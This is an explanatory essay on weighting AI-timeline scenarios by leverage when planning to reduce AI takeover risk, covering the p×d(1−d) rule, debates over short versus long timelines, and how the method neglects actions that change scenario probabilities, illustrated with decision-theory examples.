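# Leverage weighting and actions that make hard AI scenarios less likely

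## What does it mean to weight AI scenarios by leverage, and why do people do it?

Leverage weighting is a way to decide which possible futures to prepare for. A planner weights each future by how likely it is and how much good the planner's work would do in it. The method comes up mostly in discussions of advanced AI, where researchers, funders and policy staff try to lower the chance of a catastrophe without knowing when powerful systems will arrive or who will build them. Many of them conclude that they should prepare for an early arrival more than its probability alone would justify.

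A scenario is one of several mutually exclusive ways AI development could go, each with a probability attached. Planners mostly sort scenarios by date, and their "timelines" are estimates of when AI reaches a stated threshold. One common threshold is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Another is the full automation of AI research and development, when AI systems can do all the work of improving AI. The catastrophe most of these planners have in mind is a takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans. Takeover risk is the probability of that event, usually stated for one scenario. A hard scenario is one in which a catastrophe from AI is much more likely than in the others, perhaps because AI arrives before anyone knows how to make it safe, or because rival developers race and skip precautions. Leverage is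 the expected good an action does if a given scenario occurs.

Nobody can predict the arrival of world-changing AI well enough to plan for a single date. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) put his median at 2038, with an 80% range from three to a hundred years away. If such AI arrives in 2028, he expects the same US president and the same leading companies as today. By 2035, he is not confident of either. A planner with beliefs like his has to divide effort among very different worlds. An hour of work does more good in some of those worlds than in others, which is a reason not to divide effort simply in proportion to probability.

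### Probability times difference

A campaign volunteer with one free weekend can make the most difference in a district where the polls are close, because she will change little in one that her party is sure to win or lose. Jackson Wagner applied this comparison to AI in *When you plan according to your AI timelines*, a short reply to Jeffrey Ladish (2023) posted on two forums where people discuss AI risk. Wagner wrote that efforts to make AI safe matter most in futures where survival and disaster are both real possibilities. He exempted personal plans, such as whether to have children or how much to save for retirement, because those depend on what will probably happen, not on which futures are easiest to change.

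Another participant in the LessWrong copy of the thread, *When you plan according to your AI timelines*, stated the general rule that a scenario's weight is its probability times the difference one can make in it. Suppose an early scenario has a probability of 20%, and a year of someone's work would lower the risk of disaster in it by 0.3 percentage points. A late scenario has a probability of 80%, but the same work would lower the risk there by only 0.05 points. The products are 0.06 and 0.04. Rescaled to sum to one, they give the early scenario 60% of the planning weight, three times its probability.

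It is hard to know how much difference one can make in a given scenario. A third comment in the thread offered a shortcut that needs only two numbers per scenario, its probability p and the risk d of disaster in it. The proposed weight is p × (d − d²), or equivalently p × d(1 − d). The commenter relied on the intuition that people have more influence over worlds where the risk is close to 50%, but one can also derive the formula.

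Suppose a piece of safety work multiplies the odds of disaster by the same factor in every scenario. If d is the risk of disaster, the odds are d/(1 − d), and multiplying them by a constant adds a constant to their logarithm, the log-odds L = ln(d/(1 − d)). Since d = 1/(1 + e^(−L)), the risk changes with L at a rate of d(1 − d), so lowering the log-odds by a small amount k lowers the risk by about k × d(1 − d). This rate is 0.25 when the risk is 50%, 0.09 when it is 10% or 90%, and about 0.01 when it is 1% or 99%. Larger reductions follow roughly the same pattern. Halving the odds of disaster lowers a risk of 50% to 33%, a drop of 17 points. It lowers 90% to 82%, 10% to about 5%, and 99% only to 98%.

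Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster posting as kokotajlod (2020), had reasoned this way two years earlier in *What considerations influence whether I have more influence*. If humanity had a 1% chance of success without "warning shots" (smaller AI accidents that alert people to the danger) and a 10% chance with them, he wrote, he would probably do more good by concentrating on the cases with warning shots. The formula also gives those cases more weight, by a factor of about nine, since 0.10 × 0.90 is about nine times 0.01 × 0.99.

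The derivation's weak point is its assumption that the push is the same size in every scenario. A safety technique that works when developers have a year to apply it may do nothing when they have a week, and a treaty proposal may be hopeless in one decade and easy in another. A planner who believes this can keep the general rule but let k, the size of the push, vary between scenarios, so that the weight becomes p × k × d(1 − d). Much of the argument over short and long timelines is about k or d.

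The participant who stated the general rule called it a first approximation. It treats each date as a separate target, though much of the work aimed at nearby dates overlaps. Its result also depends on who applies it, because a person, a group and the same person at a particular moment can each make a different amount of difference. People who follow the rule separately may try to save different worlds with plans that interfere with each other. Failures of imagination lead people to both overestimate and underestimate their own influence, and the commenter warned that they may bend their estimates towards whatever is comfortable. According to a separate reply to Wagner, nobody can pick out one concrete future as the marginal one, because which futures are close calls depends on the strategy under consideration and on what everyone else does.

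### Planning for the futures that succeed

Ladish had started the thread with a different proposal. He asked whether to plan around the median future or the median future in which alignment succeeds, meaning that AI systems reliably do what people want. He leaned towards the second. At the time he gave a 70% chance that AGI would arrive within twenty years, and he assumed that AGI without alignment meant human extinction. But in the futures where alignment succeeds, his median date for AGI was about thirty years away, an estimate he called cursory.

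The gap comes from his guess that in more than 80% of the worlds that succeed, people would have gained at least five extra years, either by coordinating to delay building AGI or by solving alignment in a limited way and using a restricted AI system to negotiate for time. He still wanted work on this to begin at once, despite the longer horizon, because somebody has to secure those extra years.

His post thus treats the arrival date as something people can change. Changing it is a probability shift, which means an action changes how likely a scenario is. A within-scenario gain instead improves how a scenario turns out without changing its probability. The weighting rule can leave out probability shifts.

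The commenter who proposed the d(1 − d) formula objected sharply to conditioning on success as a general method, and asked why we shouldn't condition on failure instead, since those are the worlds that need the work. Conditioning on success gives the most weight to low-risk worlds, and a world with very low risk hardly needs help. The methods can give very different results, as in an invented example where the early scenario has a risk of 50%, the middle one 20% and the late one 5%.

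| Scenario | Probability | Risk of disaster | Share given success | Share given failure | Share by p × d(1 − d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 25% | 50% | 16% | 54% | 42% |
| Middle | 45% | 20% | 47% | 39% | 48% |
| Late | 30% | 5% | 37% | 7% | 10% |

Conditioning on success lowers the early scenario's weight from 25% to 16%, while using the formula raises it to 42%, close to the weight a planner would give it by looking only at the disasters.

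The example makes success-conditioning look worse than it is, because it assumes modest risks. When d is close to 1 in every scenario, the factor d in d(1 − d) barely varies, so the formula reduces to p × (1 − d), which is conditioning on success. When d is small in every scenario, the factor 1 − d barely varies, so the formula reduces to p × d, which is conditioning on failure. Oscar Delaney's *What timelines to act on* lists these as separate considerations, called "playing to your outs" and "firefighting". A person who thinks disaster is unlikely overall might choose firefighting and focus on unusually early scenarios, because much of the remaining risk is there. The median disaster might come at, say, the 20th percentile of the timelines distribution. A person who thinks disaster is very likely might play to their outs and focus on long timelines, because those are mostly the ones in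 which we survive. The two people can use the same rule and disagree only about d. Ladish's assumptions are closer to those of the second person, for whom planning around success is a fair approximation.

### The case for early scenarios

Most people who weight by leverage end up favouring early-arrival scenarios, and the reason they give most often is that these scenarios are neglected. If AI research automates itself within a couple of years, few people will have had time to work on the dangers, so each person who does will contribute a larger share. If it happens in 2045, governments and companies will have had two decades to notice the dangers. Delaney adds that the world at large is not taking a near-term "intelligence explosion" (a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI) very seriously, which gives outsized influence to those who are.

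Early scenarios are also easier to foresee. A planner who assumes AGI within three years can name the companies likely to build it, the methods they will probably use and the politicians who will be in office. Kokotajlo made this argument in 2020. He estimated that if anyone built transformative AI within seven years, there was a 40% chance it would be OpenAI, a 20% chance it would be DeepMind and a 40% chance it would be someone else. He also pointed out that people who shared his concerns already worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. Later developers might be national governments or less sympathetic firms, whom someone like him could not influence. Another user doubted that anyone could know this much, and asked why a well-funded team at Facebook or a trading firm wouldn't get there first.

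Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agreed in a comment under Ord's essay that everyone should hold a broad distribution over timelines. But he thought most people, or at least most labour adjusted for quality, should focus on short ones. He argued that those scenarios have more leverage, not only because they are neglected but also because less will have changed, so people can aim their work better, and because the risk is higher. He added that people think more clearly about concrete, near events than about distant ones, which helps them avoid some biases. He also considered early arrival fairly likely, with perhaps a 25% chance of full automation of AI research within two and a half years and 50% within five.

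Under the formula, riskier worlds have more leverage only up to about even odds. A rise in d from 10% to 40% increases leverage from 0.09 to 0.24, but a rise from 50% to 90% brings it back to 0.09. Greenblatt acknowledged that his point about risk depends on his views about how high the risk is and which interventions are best. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he also said that the safety community had concentrated too much on overly optimistic worlds, when the desperate ones are "where a lot of the risk lives". Someone who thought those worlds were almost certainly lost would have to draw the opposite conclusion from the same formula.

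Timing is another reason to give early scenarios more weight, and it doesn't depend on any claim about risk. Work on an early scenario can't be put off the way work on a late one often can. Suppose AI is equally likely to arrive in ten years or in twenty, and a fixed number of people are preparing for it. If it doesn't arrive in ten years, everyone will spend the second decade on the later scenario. Giving both scenarios the same total labour would therefore mean spending the whole first decade on the early one, even though it has only a 50% chance. Delaney calls this option value, because it is easier to switch from short timelines to long ones than the reverse. Greenblatt adds that work aimed at short timelines usually stays useful if AI comes late, more so than work aimed at long timelines does if AI comes early.

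The staffing example doesn't apply to work that compounds, because it assumes that the second decade's work can start from nothing. Building a research field or a political movement takes many successive years, which can't be compressed into the end of the period. Delaney makes an exception for such projects, and Ord relies on this point more heavily. He gives about a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives within five years, roughly the time a book needs to have its effect, so a book loses only about a fifth of its expected value to the chance that it comes too late. He guesses that a person whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should stick with it about half the time, even after allowing for timelines. He wants governments and academics to hedge more against early AI, but suspects that the specialist community is betting on it rather than hedging.

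*Timelines to what?* (tlevin, 2026) shows how much leverage estimates matter, using the example of someone considering a two-year master's degree in public policy. The calculation starts with Greenblatt's view of how the total importance of decisions about AI is spread over time, with 15% before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. These figures favor taking the degree, because most of that importance falls after graduation. Then tlevin triples the share before 2029 to reflect greater leverage and divides the share after 2036 by three. After rescaling, the shares are 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%, which favors skipping the degree and starting work at once.

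The argument depends on the factor of three, which tlevin adapted from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey and described as quite possibly wrong. If the factor were one and a half in both places, the share before 2029 would be about 24% and the share after 2036 about 28%, and the case against the degree would be much weaker.

Some people also doubt that anyone can do much in the early scenarios, and neglect makes each contribution more valuable only if contributions work at all. One reply to Kokotajlo in *What considerations influence whether I have more influence* argued that a near-term development is hard for anyone to stop when there is money to be made and the technical pieces are public. The same discussion raised the possibility that very late scenarios are neglected too, because a long slump in AI could discredit the people who had warned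 about it. Delaney notes that many people in the field are junior and will have more influence in ten years, and that the current US administration may be unusually unreceptive to advocacy for AI safety rules. He still finds the reasons to focus on shorter timelines a bit stronger, and suggests acting as though AI will arrive at about the 30th percentile of one's distribution, somewhat earlier than the median.

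### Labour, money and the kind of work

Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor argue that the usual case for early scenarios leaves out half of the calculation in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026), a research note they describe as rough and open to correction. They define leverage as the expected impact of a strategy conditional on a timelines scenario, setting aside how probable the scenario is. A footnote in the forum version, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?*, gives a formula. It values the future on a scale from 0 (the future after an AI takeover) to 1 (the best achievable future). If s is the chance of avoiding takeover in a scenario and v is the value of the future when humanity does avoid it, the scenario is worth s × v by default. Leverage is how much that product increases when the planner makes the best use of the available resources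 instead of taking some baseline action, such as doing nothing.

There are two ways to raise the product of s and v. Takeover impact is an increase in s, multiplied by v. Trajectory impact is an increase in v, multiplied by s, and comes from work such as preventing a coup that uses AI or protecting a society's ability to tell true from false. If the work raises both, the increase in v is multiplied by the improved s. Arguments for focusing on short timelines mostly concern how far one can raise s. Forethought replies that v differs between scenarios, and that raising s is worth more where v is higher.

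The note compares three dates for the full automation of AI research. If it happens by the end of 2027, a leading American company almost certainly does it, software improvements drive very rapid progress, and the world looks much as it does now, with no binding international agreement. People who worry about AI safety have money from investments in AI companies, but little time to spend it well. By 2035, China may be ahead, the current leading firms may have lost their position, and society will have had a decade to get used to systems at least as capable as today's. By 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. Progress after automation is probably slower, which could give human-level AI systems a long period to do useful safety research under human control.

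These differences have opposing effects on the value of preventing takeover. If timelines are short, the risk of takeover is higher and fewer people are working to reduce it. But a tiny group is also more likely to end up with nearly all power, which lowers the value of a future without takeover. Longer timelines give institutions more warning and better understanding, but authoritarian governments are more likely to control much of what follows. MacAskill and Taylor roughly estimate that the future is most valuable in the 2035 scenario, though they say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have favoured 2027.

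The best scenario to target therefore depends on whether a person is contributing labour or money. Forethought thinks it plausible that experienced researchers and policy staff who can start today reduce risk so much more effectively on short timelines that 2027 remains their best target. But on a two-year timeline, capable people are scarce and it is hard to find good uses for tens of billions of dollars. A longer timeline gives funders time to build organisations and train researchers, and perhaps later to hire AI workers in almost any number. MacAskill and Taylor therefore point funders towards scenarios closer to 2035.

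High takeover risk is a reason for people working to prevent takeover to favour early scenarios, because there is more risk to reduce. But it is a reason to avoid those scenarios for trajectory work, which aims to improve the futures that follow survival, because a takeover would wipe out the improvement. MacAskill and Taylor expect survival to be more likely if AI comes later, since more people will have worked on the problem and events will probably move more slowly. They allow that today's systems, trained on human text, might be unusually easy to make safe, which would favour early arrival. They leave open whether trajectory work can achieve more in 2045, because better understanding and more resources may come with much less influence over whoever is building the systems. On balance, they tentatively recommend focusing this work on long timelines.

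After the Forethought note, Greenblatt raised nearly the same consideration in a comment on Ord's essay, as the counterargument he was most sympathetic to. The counterargument is that a large share of effort might need to go toward improving futures in which humanity survives, and that this effort might have more leverage when timelines are long. He accepted neither claim but said he was very uncertain about both.

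## Where does the calculation lose an action's effect on a scenario's probability?

Leverage weighting counts the good an action does within each scenario, but some actions also change how likely a scenario is. If governments agreed to build AI more slowly, for example, AI might be less likely to arrive early but no safer if it did. The objection to leverage weighting is that it leaves out this change in probability, and so undervalues slowing AI or building coordination.

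### The three parts of an action's effect

Let p be a scenario's probability and V the expected value of the future if that scenario occurs. The expected value of the future as a whole is the sum of p × V over all the scenarios, or Σ pV. Suppose an action changes each probability by Δp and each value by ΔV, where any of these changes may be zero or negative. A scenario that contributed pV now contributes (p + Δp)(V + ΔV). Multiplying out the brackets, subtracting pV and adding up over the scenarios gives the total change:

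Σ pΔV + Σ VΔp + Σ ΔpΔV

If each scenario is a rectangle with width p and height V, raising V adds a strip of area pΔV along the top, which is the within-scenario gain. Raising p adds a strip of area VΔp along the side, which is the effect of the probability shift. Raising both also adds a corner of area ΔpΔV, which is the interaction term. These three terms add up to exactly the change in pV, however large the changes in p and V are. The interaction matters mostly when people both prevent a hard scenario and prepare for it.

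Probabilities add up to one, so any probability one scenario loses goes to the others. If an action moves probability δ from a hard scenario to an easier one, Σ VΔp equals δ times the difference in value between them. When the two are equally good, the shift adds no value, regardless of its size.

To estimate leverage in a scenario, a planner compares the scenario with and without the action, and the difference is ΔV. Multiplying each ΔV by the scenario's probability p and adding up the results gives Σ pΔV, which includes only the gains within scenarios. The planner never asks how likely each scenario would be after the action.

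Someone could make the same mistake with a vaccine. Suppose it halves the chance of infection but does nothing for people who still catch the disease. Vaccinated patients are then as ill as unvaccinated patients, and the healthy people in both groups are equally healthy. Comparing only patients with patients and healthy people with healthy people would miss the vaccine's benefit, which is that fewer people fall ill.

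### An invented example

Suppose a hard scenario has a 40% probability and a 50% risk of disaster, while an easier scenario has a 60% probability and a 10% risk. The total risk is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.26. Under the d(1 − d) rule, the hard scenario gets a weight of 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10 and the easier one gets 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.054. Rescaled to sum to 100%, the weights are about 65% and 35%, so a planner who follows the rule aims mostly at the hard scenario.

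Suppose a diplomatic effort moves ten percentage points of probability from the hard scenario to the easier one without changing the risk within either.

| Scenario | Risk of disaster | Probability before | Probability after | Share of total risk before | Share of total risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 50% | 40% | 30% | 20 points | 15 points |
| Easier | 10% | 60% | 70% | 6 points | 7 points |
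| Total | | 100% | 100% | 26 points | 22 points |

The total risk falls from 26% to 22%. The identity gives the same answer. If V is the chance of avoiding disaster, the shift is worth 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.04, and the other two sums are zero. But the rule scores the diplomacy at zero because it doesn't lower the risk of disaster within either scenario. A safety project that cut the hard scenario's risk from 50% to 49% would lower the total risk by only 0.4 points, a tenth as much, yet it would rank higher. The rule can also miss harm, since an action that moved ten points of probability to the hard scenario would raise the total risk to 30% and still score zero.

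Recalculating the weights afterwards doesn't solve the problem. With the new probabilities they are 0.075 and 0.063, or about 54% to 46%, so a planner following them would give more attention to the easier scenario. Their sum has dropped from 0.154 to 0.138, because a safety push of a given size achieves less when the riskier scenario is less likely. A planner who used that sum to measure how well things were going would count the diplomatic success as a loss. The weights can help a planner decide where further safety work would do the most good, but they can't be used to judge whether the world has become safer.

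How much of the effect the calculation loses depends on how the planner divides up the futures. If she merges the two scenarios into one, "powerful AI arrives", its risk falls from 26% to 22%, and the whole improvement counts as a within-scenario gain. A planner who sorts scenarios by arrival date will credit a treaty for stopping a race if the date stays the same, because the risk for that date falls, but she won't credit it for delaying arrival until a safer period.

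Wagner's reply in *When you plan according to your AI timelines* avoids the problem because of how he defined his scenarios. The close calls he wanted people to work on included futures in which humanity almost fails to build an international agreement on dangerous technologies. Whether the agreement gets built is still undecided in those futures, so diplomacy can do good there. A defender of leverage weighting could also define leverage broadly enough to cover every shift in a scenario's probability, but the conditional definition isn't that broad.

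### How planners come to leave it out

Planners often start from a forecast and hold it fixed. The general rule in Ladish's thread multiplies the probability of AGI in a given year by the difference a person can make to alignment in that year, and neither factor includes the effect of delaying AGI. Delaney asks which timelines to act on "for a given (broad) timelines distribution". He lists four reasons to favour shorter timelines and five to favour longer ones, but none of them is that an action could change the distribution.

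A reader of his article suggested turning it into a grid, with interventions such as international agreements or movement building as rows, date ranges as columns, and a rough leverage rating in each cell. An agreement to slow AI down could get a low rating in every column and still be the best intervention, because it would mainly move probability from some date ranges to others. Adding a second number to each cell, for how much the intervention changes the probability of that date range, would fix this.

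Holding the forecast fixed does little harm if the action is too small to change it. tlevin's example is one person's decision about a master's degree, which won't noticeably affect when AI arrives. The same leverage multipliers could mislead a government deciding whether to negotiate a slowdown.

The calculation also loses the effect when a team assumes the hard scenario will happen. For example, a team might ask what it should do if AI systems take over all AI research by the end of 2027 and governments have not agreed on anything. This helps the team rehearse for an emergency, but it assumes that prevention has failed. The scenario's probability is fixed at one whatever the team does, so Δp is zero.

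The 2027 scenario in the Forethought note includes conditions like these. When transformative AI emerges, there are no binding international agreements about it, and the US government has made no major investment in AI safety research. This is a reasonable forecast of what happens by default, but someone who plans strictly inside the scenario can't conclude that campaigning for such agreements or investment is worthwhile, because the campaign has failed in every version of the scenario.

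Ordinary phrasing makes this mistake easy to make. A commenter on Ord's essay wrote that if timelines are short, the best answer to problems other than alignment seems to be to pause AI. Taken literally, this is close to a contradiction, because a long enough pause would mean that timelines weren't short. The commenter presumably meant timelines that will be short unless somebody intervenes, which leaves a pause possible. Two people can therefore agree to "assume short timelines" and disagree, without noticing, about whether that assumption rules out slowing AI.

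Planners can also lose the effect before they calculate anything, when they list the options to evaluate. Suppose the planner in the example sees the 65% weight, decides to concentrate on the hard scenario and asks colleagues for projects that would help there. They might propose safety techniques that developers can apply quickly, better security at AI companies and emergency plans. Nobody would propose diplomacy to make the scenario less likely, because that wouldn't help people who are already in it. The planner then wouldn't evaluate diplomacy, even with a formula that counts effects on probability.

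Delaney's article makes it easy to work in this order. He matches internal policy work at AI companies with very short timelines and community building with medium and long ones, then suggests a percentile of the distribution to act on. He calls his treatment very simplistic and adds that in theory one should consider an action's impact across all timelines, weighted by their likelihood. That would stop a planner from settling on one scenario too early. But if "impact" means impact within each timeline, the calculation is still Σ pΔV, which omits the action's effect on p.

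In a reply to a reader of his essay, Ord explained that he forecasts transformative AI mainly to find the deadline by which people need to have had their impact, for instance by solving alignment or pausing AI development. Alignment has to be solved before that deadline, but a pause would move the deadline.

### Do published analyses leave it out?

The Forethought note is a good test because it defines its terms precisely. It counts two kinds of impact: preventing takeover and improving the futures that follow survival. It leaves out changing when AI arrives.

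The footnoted formula in *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?* makes the restriction explicit. With s for the chance of avoiding takeover and v for the value of the future if humanity does avoid it, the formula is:

ΔEV = [(s₁ − s₀)v₀ + s₁(v₁ − v₀)] | F

The subscript 0 marks the baseline action, 1 marks the best use of the planner's resources, and F is "some particular timeline". The bracket is an exact expansion of a change in a product, like the three-part identity. It has two terms instead of three because multiplying the improvement in v by the new survival chance s₁ already includes the interaction. But the product here is s × v, and "| F" makes everything in the bracket conditional on one timeline, so the whole expression is a single ΔV and has no term for an effect on the probability of F.

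MacAskill and Taylor acknowledge other simplifications. They treat each strategy as either reducing takeover risk or improving the future, though they note that many do both, and they assume that nobody can affect how good the future is after a takeover. They give no reason, in the text or the footnotes, for leaving out changes to the probability of F.

The charge is correct about the formula but less fair as a criticism of the note, which explicitly sets likelihood aside to address a narrower question and includes a reminder that likelihood also matters when deciding what to focus on. The omission matters little to a funder who has already chosen to support safety research and wants to know which arrival date to prepare for. But a funder choosing between safety research and a campaign to slow AI shouldn't rely on the note's ranking, because it would leave out most of what the campaign is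 meant to achieve.

The note also contains much of the information needed to estimate the missing term. In an appendix, each author estimates the chance of a near-best future if there is no AI takeover by multiplying four probabilities: that no group of fewer than twenty people ends up controlling nearly all resources, that no other catastrophe derails civilisation, that enough people with good values have power, and that these people avoid serious failures in reflecting on their values or in bargaining with people who hold different ones.

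| Full automation of AI research by the end of | Taylor's estimate | MacAskill's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

MacAskill and Taylor use these figures to decide where to reduce takeover risk. They conclude that someone should aim at 2027 rather than 2035 only if they could reduce the risk by at least 29% more there on Taylor's figures, or 54% more on MacAskill's. The same ratios also help to value a delay. If takeover were equally likely at both dates, moving probability from 2027 to 2035 would shift it to futures worth 29% or 54% more. They think survival is more likely at the later date, which would add to the gain. Moving probability from 2035 to 2045 would be a loss unless survival also became much more likely. The figures are rough guesses, and the four probabilities Taylor lists for 2045 multiply to nearly 0.16, not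 0.14, though this doesn't change how the dates rank.

The table may also misstate the value of a delay, because its estimates describe worlds in which AI arrives late for any reason, including that AI is hard to improve. MacAskill and Taylor rely on this possibility when they argue that late arrival tends to go with slower progress after automation, which gives institutions more time to respond. A treaty that postponed automation from 2027 to 2035 wouldn't make AI harder to improve, so progress afterwards could still be very fast. The world would have eight more years of science and of experience with AI, but it might miss some of the other advantages of a naturally late arrival.

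If the futures that a treaty moves into the 2035 scenario are worse than the ones already there, the scenario's average value falls, and the fall appears in the identity as a negative ΔV. The invented example avoids this complication by assuming that the futures moved by diplomacy face only the easier scenario's 10% risk.

Other writers treat scenarios as things people can choose between. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher's report *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* considers four possible futures and how each might turn out well. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* describes them as favouring one of the four, "Off Switch and Halt", as the best strategy, and interprets their report as showing that this future depends on the fewest conditions. People who prefer a scenario can try to raise its probability by bringing about the conditions it needs.

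Ladish did something similar in a footnote to the post that began *When you plan according to your AI timelines*. He guessed that a restricted AI system would probably provide more of the extra time than human coordination, but that his own efforts would matter less to the AI system route. In effect, he was comparing his influence over two ways of delaying AGI.

Some arguments for a pause sound like the objection but don't depend on it. According to *Enough about AI timelines*, demands like those of the campaign group PauseAI work across a wide variety of scenarios, including ones where AI develops faster than expected. A planner who held every probability fixed could accept this, because it means that a pause does well in every column of the grid. The commenter under Ord's essay, however, made an argument that depends on being able to change the date. The commenter thinks the field puts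 relatively too much work into solving alignment and too little into lengthening timelines, and that shorter timelines make it less likely that anyone will solve alignment. The commenter grants that the tractability of each kind of work also matters.

*The current bottleneck is political will*, a mid-2026 essay by the head of the think tank CeSIA, makes this objection explicitly against a framework that ranks worlds by how hard people are trying to make AI safe. As the essay describes it, Plan D is roughly today's world, with perhaps ten people inside each company trying to implement safety measures, while Plan A is a strong international agreement with real enforcement and a slowdown. The author says the framework "treats political will as a fixed variable rather than a strategic lever". If that is right, the framework can help people prepare for each level of political will, but it leaves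 out the value of raising the level. The author also uses risk estimates attached to the plans to argue that raising it would be worth a great deal, so the values needed for the missing term are already available, as they are in the Forethought appendix.

CeSIA does the kind of advocacy that the essay recommends, and the essay's author tells readers to discount the argument accordingly. The essay also considers a reason to leave political will out of the calculation deliberately. Governments may start to take the risk seriously late but without prompting, and the scarce thing then will be a way to verify that countries are keeping an agreement. The author doubts that political will would rise quickly enough, and thinks that waiting would waste the preparation that determines whether a crisis leads to regulation. This disagreement is about the size of Δp, so someone who has considered advocacy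 and concluded that it would change very little hasn't made an arithmetical mistake.

It is hard to tell which of the two has happened from how the field spends its effort. *The current bottleneck is political will* cites a 2025 estimate that US AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate, and proposes a ratio closer to one to one, or even three advocates per researcher. A habit of leaving out probability shifts would push staffing toward research, but the essay offers other explanations too, including that research has higher status and is safer to fund. It also recalls a 2022 post that urged more people to buy time instead of doing technical research. The prevailing response was that these people would do outreach badly and that bad outreach backfires. Those critics had considered the effect on the probabilities and expected it to be harmful.

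## When is leverage weighting correct all the same?

Leverage weighting gives the right answer when the scenarios are act-independent, meaning that their probabilities don't depend on what the planner does. Decision theorists have worked with this condition since the 1950s and have found ways to restore it when it fails. A planner who wants to count the benefits of slowing AI can therefore still use leverage weighting, but with different scenarios.

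### Comparing options state by state

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage published a theory of choice that represents a decision as a table. Each row is an option, each column is a state the world might be in, and each cell is the result of that option in that state. The philosopher Johanna Thoma describes states as conditions that are "out of my control" but matter for the choice. Rain is a state for someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, because carrying one doesn't change the weather.

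To score an option, the person multiplies the value of its result in each state by the state's probability and adds up the products. Let P(S) be the probability of state S, and let V(A, S) and V(B, S) be the values of options A and B in that state. If P(S) is the same under both options, the advantage of A over B is:

Σ P(S) × [V(A, S) − V(B, S)]

With B as the baseline, the bracketed term is the leverage of A in state S, so the expression is leverage weighting. The method therefore gives the exact difference in expected value when act-independence holds.

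When states depend on the choice, comparing options one state at a time can lead to bad advice. Titelbaum's textbook chapter *Decision Theory* repeats the story of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he shouldn't study. He overlooks that studying makes him more likely to pass.

Titelbaum also works through a more serious case, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey published in 1965. A nation is deciding whether to arm itself with nuclear weapons, and it knows that its rival will make the same choice. Nuclear weapons would make war worse, and they would also make peace worse, partly because of the danger of accidents. The table uses the probabilities of someone who believes in deterrence.

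| Option | Value if war | Value if peace | Probability of war | Probability of peace | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | −100 | 0 | 10% | 90% | −10 |
| Disarm | −50 | 50 | 80% | 20% | −30 |

Disarming is better than arming by 50 whether there is war or peace, so leverage weighting gives it an advantage of 50 whatever probabilities the planner uses as weights. But given these beliefs, disarming also moves 70 percentage points of probability from peace to war, and war is 100 worse than peace when both sides are armed. Leverage weighting leaves out the resulting expected loss of 70, which makes the expected value of disarming 20 lower than that of arming.

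The conclusion can still hold when the options affect how likely each state is. With these values, arming is the better choice only if it lowers the probability of war by more than 50 percentage points. Someone who thinks it lowers the probability by 30 points should still disarm. Similarly, a planner who realises that her work affects when AI arrives still has to estimate the size of the effect before she changes her plans.

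The condition also applies only to the options she is comparing. Suppose an AI company is choosing between two safety techniques, each of which would bring powerful AI forward by six months. Both change the probabilities of the arrival dates in the same way, so the company can compare the techniques date by date, using the earlier dates. It can't compare either technique with doing nothing in this way, because powerful AI would arrive six months later if it did nothing.

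### States about how the world would respond

Savage's theory requires states that don't depend on which option a person chooses, so someone whose states do depend on it has to define them differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the example of a smoker deciding whether to quit. She might naturally sort her possible futures by how long she lives, but smoking affects that. Savage's theory requires her to sort them by how her body tends to react to smoking, which is the same whether she quits or not.

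Leverage weighting gives the correct answer in the disarmament case once each state of the world specifies what would happen under either choice. Suppose arming never causes a war that disarming would have prevented. Then there are three possibilities: war comes either way (10%), war comes only if the nation disarms (70%), or peace holds either way (20%). Disarming is better by 50 in the first and third, but worse by 50 in the second. Weighting these differences by their probabilities gives 5 − 35 + 10 = −20, so disarming is worse by 20 in expectation.

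The philosopher David Lewis built a general theory on states of this kind, which he called dependency hypotheses, in *Causal decision theory* (1981). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a dependency hypothesis is a fully specific statement of how the things a person cares about do and don't depend causally on what she does now. The expected value of option A is Σ P(K) × V(A, K), where K ranges over these hypotheses. P(K) is the same for every option because K already covers the effects of all of them.

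Nobody could write out a fully specific hypothesis about the future of AI. A version by another philosopher, Brian Skyrms, is easier to use because it separates the factors a person can't influence, K, from those she may influence, C. Within each K, she works out how likely each C would be if she took the option, and uses those probabilities to average the results. Then she averages over the Ks, whose probabilities are the same whichever option she takes. An AI planner could treat governments' readiness to act as a K and the arrival date as a C, so the probability of each date can vary with what she does.

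In the invented example, diplomacy moved ten percentage points of probability from the hard scenario (probability 40%, risk 50%) to the easier one (risk 10%), but the rule scored it at zero. Now suppose that those ten points are an average over a 25% chance that governments would respond to advocacy with an agreement that rules out the hard scenario and a 75% chance that they would ignore it. The alternative is the safety project that lowers the total risk by 0.4 points.

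| State | Probability | Risk with no action | Risk with diplomacy | Risk with the safety project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments would respond | 25% | 26% | 10% | 25.6% |
| Governments would not respond | 75% | 26% | 26% | 25.6% |
| Expected risk | | 26% | 22% | 25.6% |

Diplomacy has a leverage of 16 points in the first state, which has a probability of one quarter, and none in the second, so its average leverage is 4 points. The safety project has a leverage of 0.4 points in both. Leverage weighting now rates diplomacy ten times as high as the safety project, which matches its real effect on the total risk. If the planner weights each state by its probability times the leverage of the better project there, she gets 4 and 0.3, so the state in which governments would respond receives about 93% of the weight. With the old scenarios, the same method led her to aim mostly at the hard one.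 If she fears that advocacy might backfire, she can add a state in which governments would react by racing and give diplomacy a negative leverage there.

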